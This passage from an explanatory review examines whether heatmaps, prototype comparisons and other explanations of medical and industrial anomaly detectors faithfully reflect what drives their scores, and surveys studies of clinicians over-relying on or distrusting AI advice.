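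The maps are also only as reliable as the alarms they accompany. At a threshold that catches 90 per cent of abnormal recordings, MMAE-ECG also flags about 46 per cent of normal ones. A doctor would see highlighted segments on those normal recordings, with no explanation that might reveal the mistake.

### Twelve ways to draw a heatmap on an ECG

Many ECG systems are classifiers, which produce no anomaly map. Researchers can add a heatmap with an attribution method, which estimates how much each reading contributed to the output. Arends and colleagues tested 12 of these methods on classifiers, so their results do not show whether an anomaly detector's own map is faithful.

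The researchers collected 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht and trained networks to recognise nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block. For each diagnosis, they trained the same network ten times from different random starting weights, giving 90 models. Mean AUROC was above 0.95 for all nine diagnoses. They kept 1,351 ECGs for testing and generated more than 1.5 million heatmaps.

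Their four experiments asked different things of the methods:

- **Do different methods agree?** Arends and colleagues applied all 12 methods to the same models and ECGs and correlated the resulting heatmaps. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Some closely related methods reached 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low.
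- **Do retrained models give the same map?** For most methods, the mean correlation between models that differed only in their starting weights was 0.41 to 0.65. The extremes were 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad.
- **Does the map depend on what the model learned?** The researchers replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation model with random values, layer by layer. Most methods' maps lost all resemblance to the originals. Those of Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some of it even after the whole model was random.
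- **Do the marked readings matter to the model?** The researchers altered the most highly marked readings in steps, up to 30 per cent of the ECG. With SmoothGrad's marks, the models' AUROC dropped to about 0.50, which is guessing. With GradCAM's marks it was still 0.92, so the models hardly needed the readings that GradCAM had highlighted.

SmoothGrad did best in two of these experiments, but its maps depended only partly on the trained weights. No method did well in every experiment, and Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

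In the experiment with retrained models, a correlation of 0.5 means that one map accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A hospital could retrain its software, see no change in accuracy, and find different segments highlighted on the same ECG. Arends and colleagues think the models probably learned different but equally valid ways to reach the same answer, so the heatmaps need not be wrong. But the ECG is the same, so at least part of what the map shows reflects the model rather than the illness.

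The set-up may have affected the results. Arends and colleagues gave the models a median beat, a single representative heartbeat computed from the ten-second recording. This removed variation between beats that would have made heatmaps hard to compare. It also removed the irregular timing that is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation, so the study provides little evidence about how well heatmaps deal with rhythm. In a published reply, *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) add that all the data came from one hospital and all the models had the same architecture. They accept the conclusion, but call for trials that compare clinicians who see only the AI's prediction with clinicians who also see an explanation.

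Arends and colleagues also propose six levels of explanation for ECG software, and they put heatmaps near the bottom:

| Level | What the software provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A prediction only | Atrial fibrillation, 97 per cent |
| 1 | The important part of the ECG | Heatmap over the P wave in lead V1 |
| 2 | How a change to the ECG would alter the prediction | A shorter PR interval makes normal rhythm more likely |
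| 3 | The clinical name of the feature | Raised ST segment in lead V2 |
| 4 | Why the feature supports the diagnosis | Raised ST segments with opposite changes in other leads suggest a heart attack |
| 5 | An expert's account, with the patient's history and the evidence | Reduced blood supply is likely, given the ECG and earlier illness |

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that doctors decide better at level 3 than at level 1. They do help classify the alternatives. Counterfactual ECGs, which alter the recording until the prediction changes, could reach level 2 or 3. Even a level 3 explanation of a long PR interval would leave out the measurement and the normal range unless the software printed them.

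### What clinicians thought of the heatmaps

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to rate heatmaps for a classifier that detects a severe type of heart attack in which an artery is completely blocked. Patients with such a blockage need immediate treatment, but two-thirds of cases are hard to identify from an ECG by eye (Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2024, *ECG-SMART-NET*), so good explanations could be valuable.

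Three clinicians read 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, first without help and then with the network's heatmaps. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the heatmaps an average of 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. They rated their confidence in the network's predictions higher, at 1.71, so that confidence probably came mostly from something other than the heatmaps, perhaps from seeing that the network often agreed with them. Their own AUROC was 0.855, close to the network's 0.872.

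The clinicians also noticed that the heatmaps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious changes in the ST segment. The researchers think this happened because the network's layers combine information across the twelve leads. Without access to the network's workings, a clinician cannot tell from such a map whether the network missed the obvious change, used it without the heatmap showing it, or detected something real in leads I and aVL.

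The study used three raters and one network, so the exact averages mean little. It also measured opinions, and a heatmap that clinicians find only slightly helpful could still improve or worsen their decisions.

### Comparison with past patients

Software can also explain a result by showing similar cases. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that this suits clinicians, who often recall typical past cases when they judge a new one. The paper describes this kind of explanation as showing which past patients a case resembles, in addition to which features matter.

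Barnett and colleagues built such a system for EEGs, ProtoPMed-EEG. It classifies 50-second recordings from intensive-care patients as seizures, as one of four seizure-like patterns, or as "other". The network converts each recording into 1,275 numbers and compares them with the numbers for a set of prototypes. Each prototype is a real EEG from an earlier patient, chosen from recordings whose category at least 20 experts had voted on. The similarities determine each category's score. The user sees the most similar prototypes, so the explanation takes the form "this EEG looks like that EEG".

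The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so the displayed cases are the ones it used, which is an advantage over the attribution methods in the Utrecht study. But the explanation covers only the last steps of the calculation. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to infer how much the height of the waves or the distance between peaks counted towards the similarity. A doctor can see that two EEGs resemble each other without knowing which resemblance mattered, just as a doctor can see a highlighted T wave without knowing what is wrong with it.

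Barnett and colleagues tested the system with eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Half of the participants had the AI's help the first time. With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent, and every participant improved.

The cause of the improvement is unclear because the AI screen showed both a similar past EEG and a bar chart of the model's predictions, and the study compared it only with having no AI. Participants could have raised their scores by picking the tallest bar and ignoring the past case. Agreement between participants also rose, from 47 to 62 per cent, as it would if they had all followed the same advice. A study would need a third condition with the bar chart alone to isolate the effect of the explanation. The researchers also chose recordings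 on which experts largely agreed, so the task was easier than ordinary clinical work.

An anomaly detector trained only on normal recordings could not copy this design directly, because it has no abnormal cases to show. It could display the closest normal recording, as PatchCore could display the closest normal patch. The doctor could then compare the patient's EEG with a normal one, but would not see which disease it resembles.

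Later work has examined whether the matches look right to people. Tang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProtoPMed-EEG, built a system that detects epileptic spikes by finding the ten most similar EEGs in its training data and averaging their labels. The system also shows how much weight each channel received. Its similarity measure includes three properties that people can name: the signal's range, variance and mix of frequencies. These properties partly explain to a doctor how two EEGs are alike.

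Four neurologists and a trainee specialist looked at 100 EEGs with clear spikes and ranked four possible matches for each. They ranked the new system's match first 47 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen EEG with the same label 10 per cent, and an ordinary prototype network's match only 5 per cent. Yet the prototype network classified EEGs almost as accurately as the new system, with an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.876. A system can thus show experts exactly the cases it used and still leave them unable to see the resemblance. Tang and colleagues did not test whether better matches lead to better diagnoses.

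*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and explanation in ECGs. Its system first learns recurring patterns from unlabelled ECGs, then assigns them to diagnoses and ties each pattern to a real recording. Seven final-year medical students judged whether its past cases were convincing matches for 20 new ECGs. They accepted 82.9 per cent of the matches, against 67.9 per cent for a system that had learned its patterns from labelled diagnoses. But the system that learned from labels was more accurate on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.900 against 0.881.

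Song and colleagues showed the students only cases that both systems had classified correctly. This separated the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the predictions, but it also meant the study could not test whether a persuasive past case would help students notice a wrong diagnosis or make them more likely to accept it.

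## Does the marked region show what the detector relied on?

An anomaly map can mislead users about a detector's score in two ways. It can mark the wrong place, such as undamaged metal when the scratch is somewhere else. It can also mark the scratch correctly even though much of the score came from other areas of the photograph. Users can catch the first failure by inspecting the metal part, but not the second, because the map marks a real defect.

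The second failure can happen even when the map records every local score correctly. Suppose a detector adds up the squared errors of all the pixels in a photograph and flags any total above 60. A scratch covers 100 pixels with a squared error of 0.4 each, and camera noise gives the other 10,000 pixels a squared error of 0.004 each. The scratch and the noise each add 40, so the score is 80 and the detector flags the photograph. On the heatmap, the scratch is a hundred times brighter than the background, which looks black. If a better camera cuts the noise to 0.001 per pixel, the background adds only 10, the score drops to 50, and the detector misses the same scratch.

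### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Researchers call a map plausible if it agrees with what people marked as the defect, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed. Pixel AUROC and AU-PRO compare a map with human labels, so they measure only plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually alter the marked region and recompute the score. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated pictures, accepts a map as an explanation only if deleting the highlighted region moves the score more than deleting a random region. Without this comparison, a map could pass simply because deleting any part of a picture changes the score a little.

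Some papers confuse faithfulness with correctness. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* calls its explanations largely faithful because they name the true type of anomaly, logical or structural, in 73.8 per cent of cases on average. That figure measures how often the explanations are correct, but a faithful explanation of a detector's mistake would name the wrong type. The paper's better argument for faithfulness is that its explanations reuse the scores that produce the decision.

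Lee measured both properties in Clef-flash, the model that answers questions about an image with probabilities. To find out what the decisions depended on, Lee divided each defective MVTec AD image into 64 blocks and replaced some of them with the matching blocks of a normal image. Replacing every block that contained part of the defect reversed the decision on 76.2 per cent of the images the model had correctly flagged. Replacing the same number of random defect-free blocks reversed it on only 3.4 per cent, so the decisions on these images clearly depended on the defects.

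Lee then compared this result with maps of the model's attention, the weights that set how much a network draws on each part of its input. Developers often display such weights as a picture of where a model looked. Clef-flash has a large main network and a small component, the head, that turns the network's output into a decision:

| Attention map | Pixel AUROC | Correlation with the effect of replacing blocks |
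|---|---|---|
| Head, as released | 0.391 | −0.016 |
| Main network | 0.863 | 0.030 |
| Head, after retraining on artificial defects | 0.896 | 0.002 |

The map from the released head located defects worse than guessing would, and the decisions hardly depended on it. When Lee hid the whole image from the head's attention, no decision changed, because information about the image still reached the head by another route. The other two maps located defects well, but neither showed which blocks mattered to the decision. Lee had trained the head to attend to defects, so its improved map is evidence that the training worked, but little evidence of how the model decides.

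The correlations may understate how faithful the maps are, because replacing a single block is a rough test. A pasted block can disturb the picture in ways unrelated to the defect, and the results changed when Lee filled the blocks differently. The effect of replacing a single block also varied a lot between products.

### The Clever Hans effect

A model that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons shows what researchers call the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintentional changes in its handler's posture and expression. A detector that relies on an irrelevant cue can likewise do well on test images and fail once that cue changes.

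Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three kinds of detector. They traced each anomaly score back to the pixels that produced it, compared the result with the defect's true mask, and calculated:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the image AUROC as a percentage. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the traced map and the mask, which is 100 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. One detector, which measured distances between features from a pretrained network, had a detection accuracy of 96.4 on toothbrushes and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was only 20.4.

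One photograph, taken from above, showed a bottle with a large contamination in its centre. An autoencoder gave the image a high score, but mostly because of fine details on the outer part of the bottle. The network could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some of the normal details.

A density-based detector, which measures how close an image is to the normal training images, had a similar problem with small holes in wood: most of its score came from the grain. Kauffmann and colleagues showed mathematically that this happens because, in images with very many pixels, the distances to all the training images become nearly equal, so the score is roughly the distance to the average normal image. The grain of any real piece of wood differs from that average and so adds to the score. The researchers concluded that these effects come mainly from how the detectors are built, so more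 normal photographs would not remove them. Combining the three detectors reduced the problem.

A high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector relied on the wrong thing. If a detector used only a quarter of the defect's pixels, such as its edges, and nothing outside the defect, the cosine similarity would be 50, and with perfect detection the Clever Hans score would also be 50. Errors in the tracing method raise the score too. A more convincing test is to change the supposedly irrelevant cue and see whether detection gets worse.

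### Better images, more missed defects

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, carried out such a test. They used a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares a photograph with the normal training photographs pixel by pixel:

s(x) = softmin over j of ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here x is the new photograph, uⱼ is the j-th normal photograph, and ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. A softmin is a smoothed minimum, so the score is roughly the distance to the nearest normal photographs. Despite its simplicity, D2Neighbors reached an F1 above 0.9 for classifying whole images, rather than pixels, on five of the 15 categories in MVTec AD: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

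Kauffmann and colleagues explained each score using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the calculation. They divided the score among the normal photographs, giving the nearest ones the largest shares, then divided each share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The resulting maps mostly highlighted the real defects. A user would probably have concluded that the detector was working as intended, although the background also contributed noticeably to the score.

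The researchers then examined which kinds of detail produced the score. A photograph can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern a photograph contains. Applying the transform and then reversing it leaves the photograph and its score unchanged, so they could add both steps to the calculation and measure how much each frequency contributed to the score.

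If the pixels in a two-pixel picture differ from the normal photograph by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The low-frequency part of the difference is (3 + 1)/√2 and the high-frequency part is (3 − 1)/√2. Their squares are 8 and 2, which also add up to 10. The same score can therefore be attributed to places, using the pixel analysis, or to coarse and fine detail, using the frequency analysis.

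For D2Neighbors, most of the background's contribution to the score came from high frequencies, while the real defects appeared mainly at middle frequencies. So although the pixel map marked roughly the right places, part of the score came from fine detail unrelated to defects.

To check whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues changed how they shrank the photographs to the detector's input size. The original method copied the nearest pixel, which keeps jagged fine detail. The new method smoothed the transitions between pixels, which improved image quality. Yet the detector's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective items it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Smoothing had removed the fine detail that raised every score, so many defective items no longer reached the threshold.

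| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| D2Neighbors with blurred input | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blurred input | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The variants support this explanation. The version using absolute differences, which give small errors across the background more weight than squares do, lost the most, while the version using fourth powers, which nearly ignore small errors, lost less. Blurring every photograph before it reached the detector removed the high frequencies and nearly all of the loss.

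PatchCore lost seven points, a smaller decline than that of D2Neighbors. The evidence about PatchCore is less direct because the researchers designed their frequency analysis for D2Neighbors. But blurring also solved PatchCore's problem, which suggests that it too was sensitive to irrelevant fine detail.

Part of the damage may come from an outdated threshold. In the scratch example, a normal photograph scores 40 with the old camera and 10 with the new one, so lowering the threshold from 60 to 30 would catch the scratch again. An engineer could also reset a real detector's threshold after changing the resizing method. But the engineer would need to know that such a harmless-looking change mattered, and a map that marked the defects correctly would not show this.

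The five categories are also those on which D2Neighbors worked best, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other products. The figures in the table come from the 2024 preprint of the research, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. In its announcement of the publication, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD stresses that less noise can make a detector miss real anomalies, just as more noise can make it malfunction.

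### LIME and SHAP on screws

In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used explanation methods to check a detector that reconstructs photographs of hazelnuts and screws. The detector was a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained with a second network that learns to distinguish its reconstructions from real photographs. Its anomaly score was the largest reconstruction error at any single pixel. With the threshold that worked best on the test images, it classified 90 per cent of the hazelnuts and 80 per cent of the screws correctly.

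The researchers applied two widely used attribution methods. LIME divides a photograph into segments, 100 in this study, and makes thousands of copies with random segments replaced. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output for each copy based on which segments were replaced, and the formula's coefficients form the attribution map. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a region is added to different combinations of other regions, and averages those changes. The version in this study repeatedly divided the photograph into smaller regions, so it didn't need fixed segments.

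Rashid and colleagues show four screws that the detector correctly flagged, even though the highest attributions fell in defect-free areas. On one screw, both LIME and SHAP gave low values to the damaged side of the thread. The researchers suggest that the detector may have flagged this screw for the wrong reason. A fault in the explanation methods could also produce the same maps.

There is good evidence that the detector is at fault. VAE-GANs often produce blurry reconstructions, with large errors along edges even on parts without defects. For a hazelnut with a cut in its shell, the reconstruction was inaccurate at the top, and both methods marked the top instead of the cut.

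LIME was sometimes at fault as well. On a hazelnut with a small hole, it marked the nut's border. When the researchers gave it segments drawn around the known defect, it located the hole better, but some confusion remained. An inspector could not make this correction in practice, because it requires already knowing where the defect is.

The researchers also had LIME explain the mean squared error, although the detector's anomaly score was the largest error at any one pixel. Suppose one pixel on a damaged thread has an error of 100, and 1,000 pixels on a sound part of the screw have errors of 20. The detector's score is 100, which comes only from the damaged thread. The squared errors add up to 10,000 on the thread and 400,000 on the sound part, so LIME would give the sound part 40 times as much weight. A user would wrongly conclude that the detector had flagged the screw mainly because of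 the sound part.

LIME was not an independent check either. To make the altered copies, Rashid and colleagues replaced segments of the original photograph with the detector's own reconstruction, then measured how far each copy was from the original. With this measure, a segment's value depends only on the squared errors inside it. LIME therefore added up the existing reconstruction errors by segment, without testing how the detector would score an altered screw. A more direct check would be whether the brightest pixel of the anomaly map lies on the defect, since that pixel alone sets the score.

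The study is good evidence that this detector reconstructed some parts badly, but weaker evidence that it flagged the screws because of their undamaged areas.

### Replacing the marked sounds of a wood planer

An anomaly detector also lets researchers replace a suspicious region with what the detector expected there. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, used this to test explanations for recordings of an industrial wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. They converted each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and trained autoencoders on 4,327 normal recordings. Of the 3,235 test recordings, 105 contained a broken, stuck or uneven board.

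The researchers compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one, trained with 30 per cent of each spectrogram hidden. For each network, they produced the detector's own error map and five attribution maps. They then replaced the marked parts of a recording with the network's reconstruction and ran the network again:

faithfulness = max(1 − E₂/E₁, 0)

E₁ is the reconstruction error of the original recording, and E₂ is the error after the replacement. If the error falls from 10 to 4, faithfulness is 0.6. If it does not fall, the marked parts did not matter to the score and faithfulness is 0.

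To measure plausibility, the team compared the maps with intervals that experts had marked in 46 anomalous recordings. They left out recordings in which the anomaly was hard to hear. The masked autoencoder did better on both measures. Its best F-score for agreement with the experts was 0.63, against 0.55 for the ordinary autoencoder. Its mean detection AUROC over five training runs was slightly lower, at 0.864 against 0.885, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

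A saliency map shows how strongly small changes to each part of the input would affect the error. It was the most plausible map, agreeing best with the experts, but the masked autoencoder's own error map was the most faithful when the researchers marked only the most anomalous few per cent. GradCAM did worst overall, and in the Utrecht ECG study it had also highlighted readings that classifiers hardly needed.

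The faithfulness test favours error maps, though. An error map marks the moments with the largest reconstruction error, and the test replaces those moments with their reconstructions, so the total error usually falls a lot. That result is fair if the question is which moments produced the score, but it does not show why the network reconstructed them badly.

Elrashid and colleagues also used a version of the test that replaced marked seconds only if they overlapped with the experts' intervals. This version can't expose a Clever Hans effect. If a network relied on a background hum outside those intervals and the map correctly marked it, the test would not replace the hum. The other version replaced marked seconds wherever they occurred, so it could detect such a dependence.

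### Removing glare from PatchCore's score

Replacing a region tests whether the detector needed that place. It does not separate two kinds of evidence in the same place, such as a crack and the glare of a lamp on it. De Santis and colleagues tried to separate them inside PatchCore by using the direction in which a patch differs from its nearest normal patch, which the map leaves out:

r = z − m

Here z is the list of features that describes the new patch, m is the list for its nearest normal patch, and r, the residual, is the difference between them. The length of r is PatchCore's local score.

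Suppose one direction in the feature space represents glare, another represents cracks, and the anomaly score is the length of the residual. A cracked patch with some glare has the residual (4, 3) and a score of 5. An uncracked patch with the same glare has the residual (4, 0) and a similar score of 4. If an engineer sets the glare component to zero and doubles the crack component, the residuals become (0, 6) and (0, 0), and the scores become 6 and 0.

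Real features do not come with such labels, so De Santis and colleagues had to find the directions first. For each product, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that described each patch's residual with at most four components from a learned list of 64. The training images, usually about 20 in total, included both normal and defective items.

The researchers then took patches on which a component was strongly active and similar patches on which it was inactive, and showed them to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images. The model described the pattern and labelled it "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain". On average, it labelled about 22 components per product as anomalies and 41 as distractors. One component on cans represented glossy glare, and one on circuit boards represented excess solder.

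Finally, they set the distractor components to zero, multiplied the anomaly components by a factor between 1 and 5, and scored the edited patches with PatchCore. They chose the factor for each product using the same small set of images. They did not change any part of the residual that the components did not describe.

| Change to PatchCore | Mean image AUROC, 40 product categories |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8724 |
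| Remove distractors | 0.8808 |
| Strengthen anomalies | 0.8819 |
| Both | 0.8857 |
| Both, with randomly chosen components | 0.8545 |

The comparison with random components shows that the choice of components mattered. De Santis and colleagues also altered the components one at a time. Removing an anomaly component lowered the scores of defective images more than those of normal ones, while removing a distractor affected both about equally. So PatchCore's score reflects both signs of a defect and variation that does little to distinguish defective items from normal ones. In one image of a normal can, removing the glare component cut the anomaly score by 29 per cent.

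The edits helped more when conditions changed. On three products tested under new lighting, positions and backgrounds, mean AUROC rose from 0.607 to 0.660. For the circuit boards in that group, it rose from 0.394 to 0.521, which is still close to guessing.

The average gain of 1.33 percentage points on the 40 categories is small, and the language model's labels account for only part of it. The researchers got about two-thirds of the gain, reaching an AUROC of 0.8811, when they labelled components without any descriptions, using only how well each one separated the normal and defective training images. Unlike PatchCore, the method also needs examples of defects. It did not improve results on MVTec LOCO AD, the dataset with logical anomalies, or average results in a five-category test with an older feature network.

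The components that the language model named also leave most of PatchCore's score unexplained. When De Santis and colleagues removed all of them and kept only the undescribed remainder, PatchCore ranked images almost as well as the original detector, with an AUROC of 0.8697. With the named components alone, AUROC was 0.8368. The two parts carry overlapping information, so these figures do not divide the score into shares. The names are also uncertain, since three language models agreed with one another on only 68 to 81 per cent of the labels. A written explanation built from such labels could describe a defect correctly and still misstate what produced the score.

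## Do inexperienced users over-rely on detectors, and do experts distrust them?

Ji and colleagues write that inexperienced users might over-rely on an opaque model because they do not understand its rationale, while experts may not trust predictions that lack well-founded explanations. They tested neither claim on users, so both are hypotheses. *MMVIAD* (2026), a paper on inspecting products from video, calls over-reliance the main risk of automated inspection, but does not test this either.

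Each claim attributes a behaviour, over-reliance or distrust, to the detector's opacity. But beginners may accept wrong outputs for reasons unrelated to opacity, and experts may reject outputs because the detector is poor. Most of the experiments below studied doctors who received diagnoses from a classifier, or from researchers posing as one.

### Four ways to use an output

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
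|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Suppose a detector judges 100 parts and gets 90 right. An inspector who accepts every verdict is also right 90 times. A second inspector rejects 8 of the 10 wrong verdicts but also 20 of the 90 right ones, and so is right 78 times (70 + 8). The second inspector over-relies far less, accepting 20 per cent of the wrong verdicts instead of all of them, but makes 22 mistakes instead of 10. A study that measured only over-reliance would rate the second inspector higher, even though the first is more accurate.

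Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, the user accepts a wrong output, for instance by scrapping a sound part that the detector flagged. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for instance by passing a cracked part whose anomaly map is blank.

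Algorithm aversion can lead to under-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) define algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?* as rejecting algorithmic recommendations in favour of one's own judgement, which people may do even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

### Wrong advice on mammograms and chest X-rays

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

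| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the inexperienced ones.

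The differences in the table probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare radiologists' performance with wrong suggestions to their performance with right ones, rather than without AI, so they also include the help that radiologists got from the right suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. They studied 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with the help of written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent misdiagnosed both of these cases, compared with 42 per cent of the other doctors. The wrong advice was resisted both times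 by 28 per cent of the radiologists and 17 per cent of the other doctors. Because each doctor received wrong advice only twice, these percentages are only a rough measure of how easily the doctors could be misled.

Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. This weakens Ji and colleagues' explanation, because doctors who thought a radiologist had advised them had no opaque model to misunderstand, yet they also followed wrong advice. A general tendency to agree with advice would explain the result equally well. Testing the effect of opacity directly requires showing people the same output with and without an explanation, as researchers have done with Siemens factory workers and with radiologists.

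Experienced users can over-rely on detectors. In *Automation bias in action*, a study from the British breast-screening programme, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience to examine 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images when using the system, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

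The system's false alarms had no such effect. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, or they may have improved with practice, since everyone read the images without AI first.

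Taib and colleagues compared the same readers on the same images with and without AI, so their study gives better evidence of harm than the gaps in the table above. But it was a small pilot, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The study's main lesson for detectors is that a missing mark can mislead experts more than a wrong one.

### What the user would have decided alone

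A person who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it, so researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI's predictions, at least four weeks apart. Across the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 83.2 per cent without the AI and 91.7 per cent with it.

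The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists' final diagnoses in those 120 readings were as follows:

- 26 were correct.
- 93 matched the AI's error. In 81 of these, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in 12 the pathologist had been right.
- One was wrong in some other way.

Under the four-cell table, all 93 matching diagnoses count as over-reliance, a rate of 78 per cent. But the AI may have led pathologists away from a correct diagnosis in at most 12 of them. The other 81 cases were probably hard for both people and software, although the AI's agreement may have stopped an unsure pathologist from looking further.

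The 12 lost diagnoses are only 0.2 per cent of all readings, mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. At most 39 (26 + 12 + 1) of the 120 readings were correct without the AI, so pathologists who had been right alone switched to the AI's error at least three times in ten. This estimate is rough because the 120 readings by eight pathologists cover only about 15 different cases, and people sometimes change their minds between readings without outside influence.

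The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points from the AI, and the four senior ones gained 4.4. It is mostly appropriate for beginners to rely heavily on a system that is right 98 per cent of the time. They would be over-relying on it if it got worse and they did not notice.

Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases where a wrong AI output overturned a correct judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical studies. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

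Complete beginners do not accept everything an AI tells them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The students gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score and a heatmap, then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right on 35 of the 50.

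The students accepted a wrong prediction in 15.6 per cent of all decisions and rejected a right one in 19.1 per cent. The AI was right more often than wrong, so they accepted about half of its errors and rejected about a quarter of its correct predictions. After seeing the prediction, they changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. They accepted a wrong prediction in roughly 400 decisions, all measured as over-reliance, but at most about one in seven of these replaced a correct answer. The share in the pathology trial was similar, at 12 out of 93.

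These rates depend on whose labels count as correct. The figures above use the labels in a public database. Three doctors who regraded the X-rays found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the remaining 27, measured over-reliance was 11.4 per cent with the database's labels and 7.8 per cent with the doctors' grades, although the students' answers were the same.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

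In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, while less specialised doctors did not. Yet the radiologists followed the supposed AI advice as much as the supposed human advice. A survey of their opinions alone would have suggested under-reliance that did not appear in their diagnoses.

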